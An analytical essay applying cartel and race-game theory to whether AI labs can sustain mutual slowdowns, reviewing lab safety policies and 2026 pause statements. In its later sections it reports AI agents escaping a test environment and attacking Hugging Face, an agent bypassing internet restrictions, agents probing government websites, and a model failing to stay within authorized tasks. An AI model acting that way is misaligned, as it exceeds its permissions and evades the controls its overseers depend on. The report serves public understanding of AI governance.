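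Socially minded organizations could easily be caught colluding more often than others, because an organization that believes its agreement serves the public has less reason to hide it. The Overlap Group, for example, made little secret of its meetings. Such organizations could also be caught less often, if investigators trust charities and public companies more than private firms. To test the theory properly, researchers would need to know what organizations valued before they had a chance to collude, and then follow them whether or not anyone caught them.

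### Carmakers that limited emissions cleaning

Most cartels restrict output or raise prices, but firms can also agree to hold back a technology. On 8 July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had done so with technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. Their cars injected a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. More AdBlue cleaned the exhaust better but required a larger tank or more frequent refills.

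At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also assured one another that none would clean the exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although the technology allowed it. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of about €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not accuse the three of agreeing to cheat on emissions tests, which was a separate scandal at Volkswagen.

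The carmakers' agreement lasted about five years, and it may have been easy to keep. Rivals could see the size of a tank once a car went on sale, and a company that cheated would not necessarily have gained much, because cleaner exhaust mainly benefits people who live near busy roads rather than the person who buys the car. The companies therefore needed only a mild threat to deter cheating.

Firms that put substantial weight on harm to outsiders would have had no reason to make this agreement. Yet all three companies advertised their environmental efforts, and BMW ranked first among carmakers in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index in several of those years. Anyone who relied on such statements and rankings would have badly overestimated how much weight the companies gave to clean air when it raised their costs.

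Gomez Martinez and colleagues describe similar behavior in other industries. Truck manufacturers, whom the Commission also fined, coordinated to delay lower-emission engines as part of a wider cartel. In the 1920s the Phoebus cartel shortened the life of light bulbs. Makers of washing powder used a joint program for smaller, environmentally friendlier packages as cover for fixing prices. The program had a real public purpose, and working on it together gave the companies the opportunity to collude.

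## Does the cartel result carry over to AI laboratories that agree to slow down?

The cartel result carries over only in part. An AI laboratory that values the gains to users and society from faster AI as a good in itself has less to gain from a mutual slowdown than a pure profit-maximizer, and less to lose when the slowdown collapses. But AI development may also cause a catastrophe, which would destroy the benefits that a slowdown only delays. A lab that cares about both the benefits and the risk of catastrophe may want restraint more than a pure profit-maximizer does.

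No published model appears to combine a weight on consumer surplus with an agreement among AI labs to slow down, so applying the cartel result to these labs is an argument by analogy. Existing models of AI races cover parts of the problem. The figures below that add a concern for users to those models, or apply the Cournot market to AI, are illustrations rather than published results.

### From output to pace

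| In a cartel | Between AI laboratories |
|---|---|
| Output | Pace of development, or capability released |
| Profit | Revenue and market position |
| Consumer surplus | Benefits of AI to users and society |
| Cheating | Speeding up, openly or in secret |
| Punishment | The rival returns to full speed |
| One period | The time a rival needs to notice and respond |

If two labs agree to develop their models more slowly than they could, users lose something, as buyers do when a cartel cuts output. When the agreement collapses, users get better models sooner. A lab that values the benefit to users counts that as a gain, so the collapse hurts it less than it would hurt a lab that doesn't.

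Concern for consumers barely raises the critical discount factor δ* when firms choose quantities, but raises it sharply when they choose prices. Labs resemble firms that choose quantities if they have too little computing power to serve everyone. They are closer to firms that choose prices if customers can all move at once to whichever model is best.

It also matters who sets the target. If outsiders set a pace for safety reasons and labs that value AI's benefits think it far too slow, the labs may be unable to sustain it, just as socially concerned firms could not always sustain a target that suited firms seeking only profit.

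### Benefits delayed and benefits destroyed

When a cartel cuts output, buyers never receive the goods it withholds that year, but a slowdown in AI mostly postpones the benefits. Suppose a lab discounts the future at 3 percent a year and believes that development carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. Waiting a year reduces the value of the expected benefits by 3 percent, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to less than about 17.5 percent. This threshold does not depend on the size of the benefits, because delay and catastrophe both reduce them proportionally. However, people who would die during the delay lose the benefits entirely, so a lab that gives those people special weight will be less willing to wait.

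An early model of AI races also suggests that valuing the benefits can make developers more careful. In it, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, have several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, the highest score wins, and the winner avoids disaster with probability s. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is its enmity towards the others. When nobody knows how capable any team is, each chooses

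s = μ/(en),

or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Here n is the number of teams, and μ measures how much capability counts compared with risk-taking.

A team that values AI's benefits no matter who delivers them has low enmity (e), so it takes more care and has less need of an agreement. With two teams and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent at e = 1, 33 percent at e = 0.75 and zero at e = 0.5. A pact on full safety would raise each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.50 at e = 1 but add nothing at e = 0.5. The teams choose only once, so we can't tell from the model whether a pact would last.

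A more recent model includes the losses from delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three labs that each choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three stand to gain. In the assumed baseline, racing labs devote 50 percent to this research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would cut the research share to 0.06 percent, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6 percent.

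Gan leaves consumer surplus out of the labs' objective, but the formula can accommodate it. In a race, a lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB),

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, Π is the prize and B is what each lab receives whether or not it wins. The parameter κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds. In the baseline Π is three times B, and the required reduction is 8.3 percent a month.

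If each lab also values benefits to users at 2B, whoever wins the prize, its guaranteed stake triples and the required reduction falls to 4.5 percent. Halving κ changes the formula by the same amount, and Gan reports that doing so cuts research to 8 percent, lengthens the period to 29 months and lowers the risk to 49 percent. Concern for users therefore slows these labs down, because a catastrophe would destroy those benefits.

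Concern about harm has a larger effect in this model. Each lab normally counts only a third of the hazard its own research adds. If each counted all of it, research would fall to 3.1 percent and the risk to 33 percent. A voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not hold under either change, since each lab would still gain by speeding up. Labs choose their pace once and for all, so rivals cannot retaliate.

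### A slowdown held together by the threat of a race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) contains the published model closest to a mutual slowdown. Two profit-maximizing firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from zero to a maximum speed of 1. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1, and sets the level of capability that is safe. There is no danger while neither firm exceeds that level. If either firm exceeds it, both face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

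The firms can either race or pace, which means advancing together exactly as fast as safety does. If the risk above the threshold is a constant rate λ, pacing can last only if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra growth in profit that both firms get from racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the risk is not too high, a grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both firms prefer pacing to racing. There is no separate condition on patience, because each firm immediately sees when its rival speeds up, so a firm that cheats gains nothing before the other responds.

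In a footnote, they remark that pacing would be easier to support if firms took any of society's losses from a disaster into account. They do not consider firms that value the benefits to users, but such firms would mind a rival's progress less, which means a lower β. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, pacing requires a disaster rate of at least 0.50 per unit of time. If concern for users lowers β to 0.5, the required rate rises to 0.75. If β instead stays at 1 and each firm counts losses to others as large as its own, a disaster is twice as bad for the firm and the required rate falls to 0.25. With both concerns, the required rate is 0.375.

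These opposing effects resemble the net weight φ, the weight on benefits minus the weight on harm. An AI lab's φ depends on its beliefs as well as its values, since two labs that care equally about people will behave differently if only one expects a catastrophe.

If the danger is great enough, labs may not need the threat of punishment to slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most kinds of work, face a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, offers less than its advocates expect and makes opponents more likely to race, so racing is not in a country's own interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far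 more capable than people.

The dispute is mainly about how a party fares if it races while the other holds back. If it still does better than under mutual restraint, restraint has to be backed by the threat of punishment. If the added danger outweighs the advantage, each party only needs to be confident that the other will hold back too.

### A race that may end at any time

A lab will care less about future cooperation if the race may be over before it arrives. Another company could overtake both labs, a government could take control, or a breakthrough could make the agreement irrelevant. If the game ends with probability p after each period and payoffs then stop, the effective discount factor is δ(1 − p), and restraint requires

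δ(1 − p) ≥ δ*.

The following figures give the highest value of p at which full restraint survives, for δ = 0.98.

| Weight on benefits | Highest p, quantities | Highest p, prices |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 46% | 49% |
| θ = 0.2 | 45% | 31% |
| θ = 0.4 | 43% | 9% |
| θ close to 0.5 | 42% | 0% |

Under quantity competition, the chance that the race ends soon (p) matters far more than the labs' concern for users (θ). If p rises from 10 to 50 percent, the agreement cannot last at any θ, while raising θ from 0 to almost 0.5 lowers the highest p at which the agreement can last by only four percentage points. Under price competition, concern for users matters as much as the chance that the race ends.

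Restraint is harder to sustain when the finish line is known than when it is random. An earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), separates races with a near finish from races with a distant one. In each round, a developer can follow safety procedures, which cost money and slow it down, or ignore them and advance faster at its own risk.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment on a two-player race with a random ending. Safe development moves a player one step forward and costs 1, while unsafe development moves the player one and a half steps at no cost. After the fifth round and each later one, the game has a 20 percent chance of ending. The effective discount factor is therefore 0.8, well above the Cournot threshold of 0.53. But the game also has a final prize of 100, compared with a prize of 4 in each round, so ground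 lost early can still matter at the end. The main finding is that players turn to unsafe development when they fall behind. In a real race, it would be hard to tell whether a lab that sped up in response to its rival was punishing a breach or trying to catch up.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play the same game and found that they followed more extreme policies than people did. In that game, each unsafe choice raises the chance that the company making it will lose everything, while its rival keeps its winnings. In *To regulate or not*, too, the risk falls only on the company that takes it. Such games can show how a company's fear of its own failure affects a race, but they leave out the harm to outsiders that could give a lab a negative φ.

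### Winning before the rival can respond

The condition for δ* assumes that a cheater's advantage ends when its rival responds. A cartel member that overproduces one year can cut its output the next, but a lab that builds a more capable system keeps it after the agreement collapses. The lab could use that system to speed up its research until its rival could not catch up.

Let k be the probability that a cheat gains such a lead before its rival responds, and W^L its payoff in every later period if it does. Restraint then requires

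W^C ≥ (1 − δ)W^D + δ[kW^L + (1 − k)W^N].

The last bracket replaces certain punishment with a gamble between winning outright and returning to competition. However patient the labs are, restraint fails if k exceeds

(W^C − W^N)/(W^L − W^N).

The table applies this to the market with price 1 − Q and no costs, assuming a lab with a lasting lead gets the whole market to itself.

| Net weight φ | Highest k at which any agreement can last | δ* if k is 5% |
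|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6% | No agreement possible |
| 0.2 | 6.4% | 0.84 |
| 0 | 10% | 0.69 |
| −0.5 | 15% | 0.61 |
| −1 | 18% | 0.59 |

A small chance of a lasting lead weakens the agreement more than a large chance that the race ends. It also makes the labs' values matter much more, because a benefit-valuing lab still wants to win but gains very little from the agreement. At φ = 0.4, a 2 percent chance of a lasting lead is enough to make such a lab cheat.

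One remedy would be for every lab to publish its findings immediately. In Gan's three-lab model, none could then get ahead of the others, and research would fall to the same 0.06 percent as under the common rule. In practice, labs would publish with some delay, and publication would also help foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines a lasting lead in an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. Each gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. A country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. These payoffs are chosen for illustration. If a country that cheats is caught in time, the race resumes, so the chance of catching it must be at least

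(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 0.32.

This is the formula for δ* with the probability of timely detection in place of the discount factor.

In Gan's scenario, the leader starts six months ahead. If it stopped and its rival didn't, the rival would need 12 months to catch up. But computing power doubles every six months even while both countries comply, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. After a two-year pause, the rival could catch up in less than six months. With the monitoring costs that Gan assumes, the countries would no longer find the agreement worthwhile after about 19 months. If the rival had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause, and on the same assumptions no agreement could begin.

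Each period of a repeated cartel agreement is like the last, but a pause in AI may become harder to keep each month, even if both sides comply fully and nobody's values change.

### Would a worried lab carry out its threat?

A cartel member can credibly threaten to compete, but an AI lab's equivalent threat is to return to full speed, which adds to the danger that led it to slow down.

In Gan's two-country game, valuing survival more can support mutual restraint, but beyond a certain point it undermines it. Let Y be the value that a country places on avoiding catastrophe, apart from any value it places on controlling the technology. At Y = 1, as in the example, deterring cheating requires at least a 32 percent chance of timely detection. At Y = 2, the required chance falls to 25 percent because mutual restraint is more attractive. Once Y exceeds 3, however, a country that catches its rival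 cheating would rather keep waiting than restart a dangerous race, so the rival can cheat without fear of a response.

Gan finds the same problem in a higher-risk version, where a race from the start carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. During the first six months, the leader won't restart whatever its rival does, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, which makes the threat more credible. With the assumed monitoring costs, the agreement can then hold from about month 6 to month 10.

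Altruists who were unwilling to punish a cheat had the same difficulty. Concern about harm helps labs keep an agreement only if they would still respond to cheating, or if their rivals are as afraid of racing as they are. A milder response, such as speeding up for a limited time, might be more credible than an unlimited race but would deter less.

### Hidden progress

In a Cournot market each firm sees its rival's output at the end of the period. A lab can work on a new model for months before anyone outside knows. If cheating goes unnoticed for n periods, the cheat collects W^D in all of them, and the condition becomes

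δⁿ ≥ δ*.

If the race has a 5 percent chance of ending each month and labs don't otherwise discount the future, profit-maximizing labs under quantity competition can sustain restraint when they discover cheating within about 12 months. For labs with θ close to 0.5, the limit is 11 months. Under price competition, it is more than 13 months for profit-maximizers but only about two months at θ = 0.4. This calculation assumes that the cheating lab has gained no lasting lead by the time its rival finds out.

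In one version of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's progress stays secret until it deploys the results after a delay L. A firm that secretly races during this time gains a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps even after its rival responds by racing. Pacing fails at low risk, however short the delay, and survives at intermediate risk only up to a maximum delay. At high risk, it can last whatever the delay, because firms would rather pace than expose themselves to disaster.

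With the parameters used earlier and a disaster rate of 0.9, pacing between profit-maximizers can last if they learn of each other's progress within 0.61 units of time. In that time, a racing firm's progress could multiply its profit by 3.4. If concern for users lowers β to 0.5, the limit falls to 0.40 units, enough time to multiply profit by 2.2. If firms instead count losses to others that are as large as their own, pacing can last however long the delay. Labs that value benefits to users therefore need to learn of each other's progress sooner than profit-maximizers do, but labs that fear harm to others may not need to learn of it at all.

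A slowdown could reduce secrecy, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will increase it. But more information doesn't always make developers safer. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 1 have a 50 percent chance of disaster if they know nothing about either team's capability. The chance is 67 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and also 67 percent if each knows both.

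Armstrong and colleagues consider teams that learn how capable they are before making a one-time choice about safety. A team that finds its rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms have already agreed on a pace and can use information to see who has broken the agreement. Labs considering an agreement may therefore want to check one another's compliance without revealing everything about their capabilities.

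### Rising stakes

In the basic model, the market is the same size in every period. If all payoffs instead grow by a fraction γ each period, future cooperation becomes more valuable, and the effective discount factor is δ(1 + γ)(1 − p). With δ = 0.98 and growth of 20 percent per period, profit-maximizers in the Cournot market can sustain restraint as long as p is no more than 55 percent, compared with 46 percent without growth.

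This helps only if the payoffs from cheating, cooperating and competing all grow together. Just before a breakthrough, the gain from cheating may jump while the later losses from punishment stay the same. If that gain triples, δ* rises from 0.53 to 0.77. An agreement that lasts through years of steady progress could therefore fail shortly before the breakthrough it was meant to delay.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits grow faster when firms race than when they pace. If the gap between these growth rates, α − β, doubles, the disaster rate needed to sustain pacing doubles too. Fudenberg and Koh also find that when a firm's profit grows very quickly with its own capability, some arrangements in which firms take turns developing can leave both better off than steady pacing. An agreement to slow down therefore need not hold both labs to the same speed at all times.

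A larger prize can even lead firms to pursue an outcome they expect to be bad for them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firms if the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though the expected value is negative. Firms in that position would presumably welcome a binding agreement to stop, but the large market that makes an agreement attractive also increases the gain from being the first to break it.

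### Disagreement about the danger

Labs that disagree about the risk also disagree about how far to slow down and who should do it. Suppose a lab's pace is treated as its output in the Cournot market, and one lab has φ = 0.2 because it sees little danger, while a more worried lab has φ = −0.5. Without an agreement, the confident lab produces 0.52 and the worried lab 0.09, so the worried lab has little output left to cut in return for the other's restraint. If both cut by the same percentage, the confident lab will accept a cut of at most 13 percent.

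The two labs could cut total output much more if the worried lab stopped altogether. In return, the confident lab would accept a cut of up to 42 percent and be no worse off than without an agreement. But the lab that fears development least would then be doing all of it.

When there are many developers, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls this problem the "unilateralist's curse" and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A pact between two leading labs to slow down would have little effect if one of these programs could overtake them.

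Even labs that agree about the danger may not trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each stop developing permanently. Disaster becomes more likely as the more advanced firm's technology progresses, and the risk disappears once both have stopped. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both will have stopped by the time another month of development adds no more to profit, in percentage terms, than it adds to the risk of disaster. Neither firm needs to threaten punishment, because the first to stop knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

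That changes if each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. Fudenberg and Koh study a version of the model in which each firm would prefer to stop as soon as its rival did, but learns of the rival's decision with a delay. They find that the outcome depends on how much the firms trust each other. When trust is low, both race until a disaster occurs. When trust is intermediate, they may stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

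A lab that sees no danger would look much like a rival that never stops, even if it was acting rationally on its own beliefs. Faster detection does not always solve this problem, because at intermediate levels of trust it can at first make stopping less likely. Each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop.

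## What have AI laboratories promised about slowing down, and what have they done?

Since 2018 the leading AI laboratories have moved from promising to hold back individually towards asking for a way to do so jointly. By early December 2026 they had announced no joint limit on the pace of development. OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some training on their own, mostly after their systems misbehaved, while rivals kept releasing new models. Whether two labs could keep an agreement to hold back is still untested, because they have not made one.

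### Promises that came to depend on rivals

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. A company that means this hardly minds who wins, and in *Racing to the Precipice*, low enmity of this kind made teams careful. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and in late 2026 it was still competing with all of them.

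The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restated a 2023 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The old policy, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each required. Anthropic would pause if a model reached a level before those safeguards were in place. A footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor dangerously went ahead without equivalent ones, but the main promise did not depend on what rivals did.

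Keeping such a promise alone puts a laboratory at a disadvantage. In the Cournot example, a firm that holds back alone loses 16 percent of its profit, while its rival earns 27 percent more. The rival also has no reason to hold back too, since the first firm will do so regardless.

Anthropic gave up the promise on 24 February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. It was blunter with Business Insider, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

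Anthropic narrowed its promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which remained in the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

A lab that is eight months ahead can stop for several months and still be first. Two labs that are level would not have to stop at all under such a rule, although the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model had the most reason to cut corners when the race was close. The rule therefore requires restraint mainly when a lab would lose little by it.

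*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Such distrust would weaken mutual restraint, which depends on what each lab expects of the others. But a promise does little to reassure rivals if they expect competition to make the lab abandon it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already allowed for rivals' behavior in their safety policies. OpenAI reserved the right, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had actually changed, announce the adjustment and still keep its own safeguards more protective. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its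 adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

These clauses let a lab relax its safeguards when a rival does, which keeps a careful lab from falling behind, but they are unlikely to deter reckless releases. They slightly resemble the threats that hold a cartel together, except that retaliation in a cartel makes the cheat lose money. If OpenAI answered a reckless release by weakening its own safeguards, most of the added danger would fall on the public, and the reckless lab might lose nothing.

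### A request for brakes

In late July 2026, about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They feared that labs close to automating AI research might soon improve their systems faster than anyone could understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing the development of all the most advanced models at once.

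Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among those who signed the statement. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Decoder pointed out that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down if it became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

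Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) interpreted the sentence on competitive pressure as describing the classic prisoner's dilemma, in which any lab that slows down alone risks defeat. The sentence also fits a milder problem, in which a lab would gladly slow down once it knew the others had. If the labs face the milder problem, the tools in the request might be enough.

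John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it helps establish "common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. Cartel theory assumes that this step has already happened. He also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms for coordination themselves, before the government became involved. Signing was easy for the labs, however, and obliged none of them to do anything.

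### Amodei's case for slower progress

Amodei has written more than any other lab leader about what AI could do for people. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), he argued that most people underestimate "just how radical the upside of AI could be", though he also worried that AI companies praising their own technology can "come off like propagandists". On 12 September 2026, he called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), again beginning with the benefits. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

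Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about speed. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. He thought it had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was a July attack by a large group of OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

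Amodei saw little point in slowing down in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have revealed little about later dangers. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

In the models of AI races, the value of another month's delay also depends on how much danger it removes. Amodei could favor a slowdown in 2026 because he expects more safety from each month of waiting than he did in 2023, even if his concern for patients and victims has not changed.

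The delay would still harm patients, particularly those like Amodei's father, who cannot be helped by a cure that arrives two years late. The participants in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed how an 18-month pause would affect cancer cures. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so an 18-month delay to a treatment that saved one patient in ten would lead to about 1.5 million more deaths. A lab leader who takes both the cures and the danger seriously has to weigh those deaths against a risk nobody can measure well.

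Amodei wanted labs to keep training models rather than halt, but to take enough time to make them safe. Under his plan, Anthropic would first admit outside evaluators on its own, companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and governments would finally seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He argued that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work without sacrificing "commercial advantage" or the United States' lead. Mutual restraint usually appeals to rivals for this reason, since a lab that slows down when its rivals do keeps its position relative to them.

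### How the other labs replied

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, though they did not all endorse the same thing. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes a reply from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and wrote that he would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India observed in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* that neither Altman nor Musk had accepted the full plan.

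Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help prevent misuse by customers, but it would do much less about recursive self-improvement or agents that escape during testing, because both happen inside the lab. Users would also lose the benefits of those capabilities, which is a large loss for a lab that values those benefits.

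Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was less supportive. On 15 September he implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view each company can look after its own products, but no company acting alone can remove a danger that every lab adds to.

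David Sacks, who advises President Trump on science and technology, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his argument that Anthropic and OpenAI don't need anyone's permission to do so, because they are a duopoly at the frontier and their lead is growing.

If Sacks is right about the lead, the labs have the best conditions for tacit restraint, since two firms can sustain it more easily than three or ten. His argument is weaker if other labs could catch up while the leaders waited, and Amodei evidently thinks they could. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him as preferring regulation of all US frontier companies because it would cover those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The magazine objects that such rules would protect Anthropic from newcomers.

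Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) offers a useful way to judge the plan. Admitting evaluators costs Anthropic money and makes its work less confidential, so admitting them is a believable sign that the company means what it says. The other two steps would also bind competitors, so a firm that wanted only profit might ask for them, particularly if it was ahead.

### Pauses after a lab's own failures

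OpenAI had already slowed down by the time Amodei wrote. In the July incident, about 1,200 agents escaped their isolated environment during a test of hacking ability. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training and work on its next model, Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said that it had stopped for two weeks its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and had held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

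Anthropic had experienced similar but less severe incidents. On 31 August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work again in September. During a training run on 20 September, an agent got around restrictions on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company was also pausing other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that let those models operate tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

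A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized tasks in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

| 2026 | What the lab held back | What prompted it | Rivals' releases in the same weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI: two weeks of some training, and its largest run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face | xAI's Grok 4.6, Meta's Muse Glimmer |
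| August | Anthropic: riskier training and outside hacking tests, for several weeks | Incidents during testing | xAI's Grok 4.6, Meta's Muse Glimmer |
| September | OpenAI: training and tool use of its most capable models | Agents that evaded controls | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon |
| September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon |

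Google gave only limited access to Gemini 4 Argon at first, so its announcement on 30 September was not a full public release.

None of these pauses was an offer to rivals. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which it could decide regardless of what Anthropic or Google did. It also didn't call off the September pause immediately after its rivals' releases, as it might have if it had been holding back in the hope that they would too.

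The condition for δ* has little bearing on such a decision. A lab will pause after an accident if the expected damage from continuing, to itself and to anyone else it cares about, exceeds what it would lose by delaying. The damage to itself may be enough to make a lab that cares only about profit pause. Sacks made this point in September, listing exposure to product-liability claims and customers' dislike of unpredictable models as ordinary business reasons to slow down. For example, a company that sells agents to banks would presumably not want to release one that ignores instructions.

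Employees may have added to the pressure. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, many at OpenAI and Anthropic believed by late November that their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. A lab that ignored these employees could lose them to a more cautious competitor.

Amodei relies on this kind of competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Other companies then became much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It doesn't require punishing labs that hold back, because a lab that adopts the practice is better off even if its rivals don't adopt it.

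This probably works best for practices that barely slow a lab down, such as publishing a risk assessment. A long delay is harder to spread this way, since a lab that copies it gains a few recruits but loses months. Amodei also concedes that the method works better for a leading company, and that leading accelerates the whole field.

### What Anthropic would do alone

In Part 2 Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of safety than it could yet meet. No incident had prompted the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Smaller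 experiments continued and will make up for part of the lost time.

This comes closer to deliberate restraint than any of the earlier pauses. But it did not depend on what rivals did, and Anthropic may have lost less by it than a lab further behind would have.

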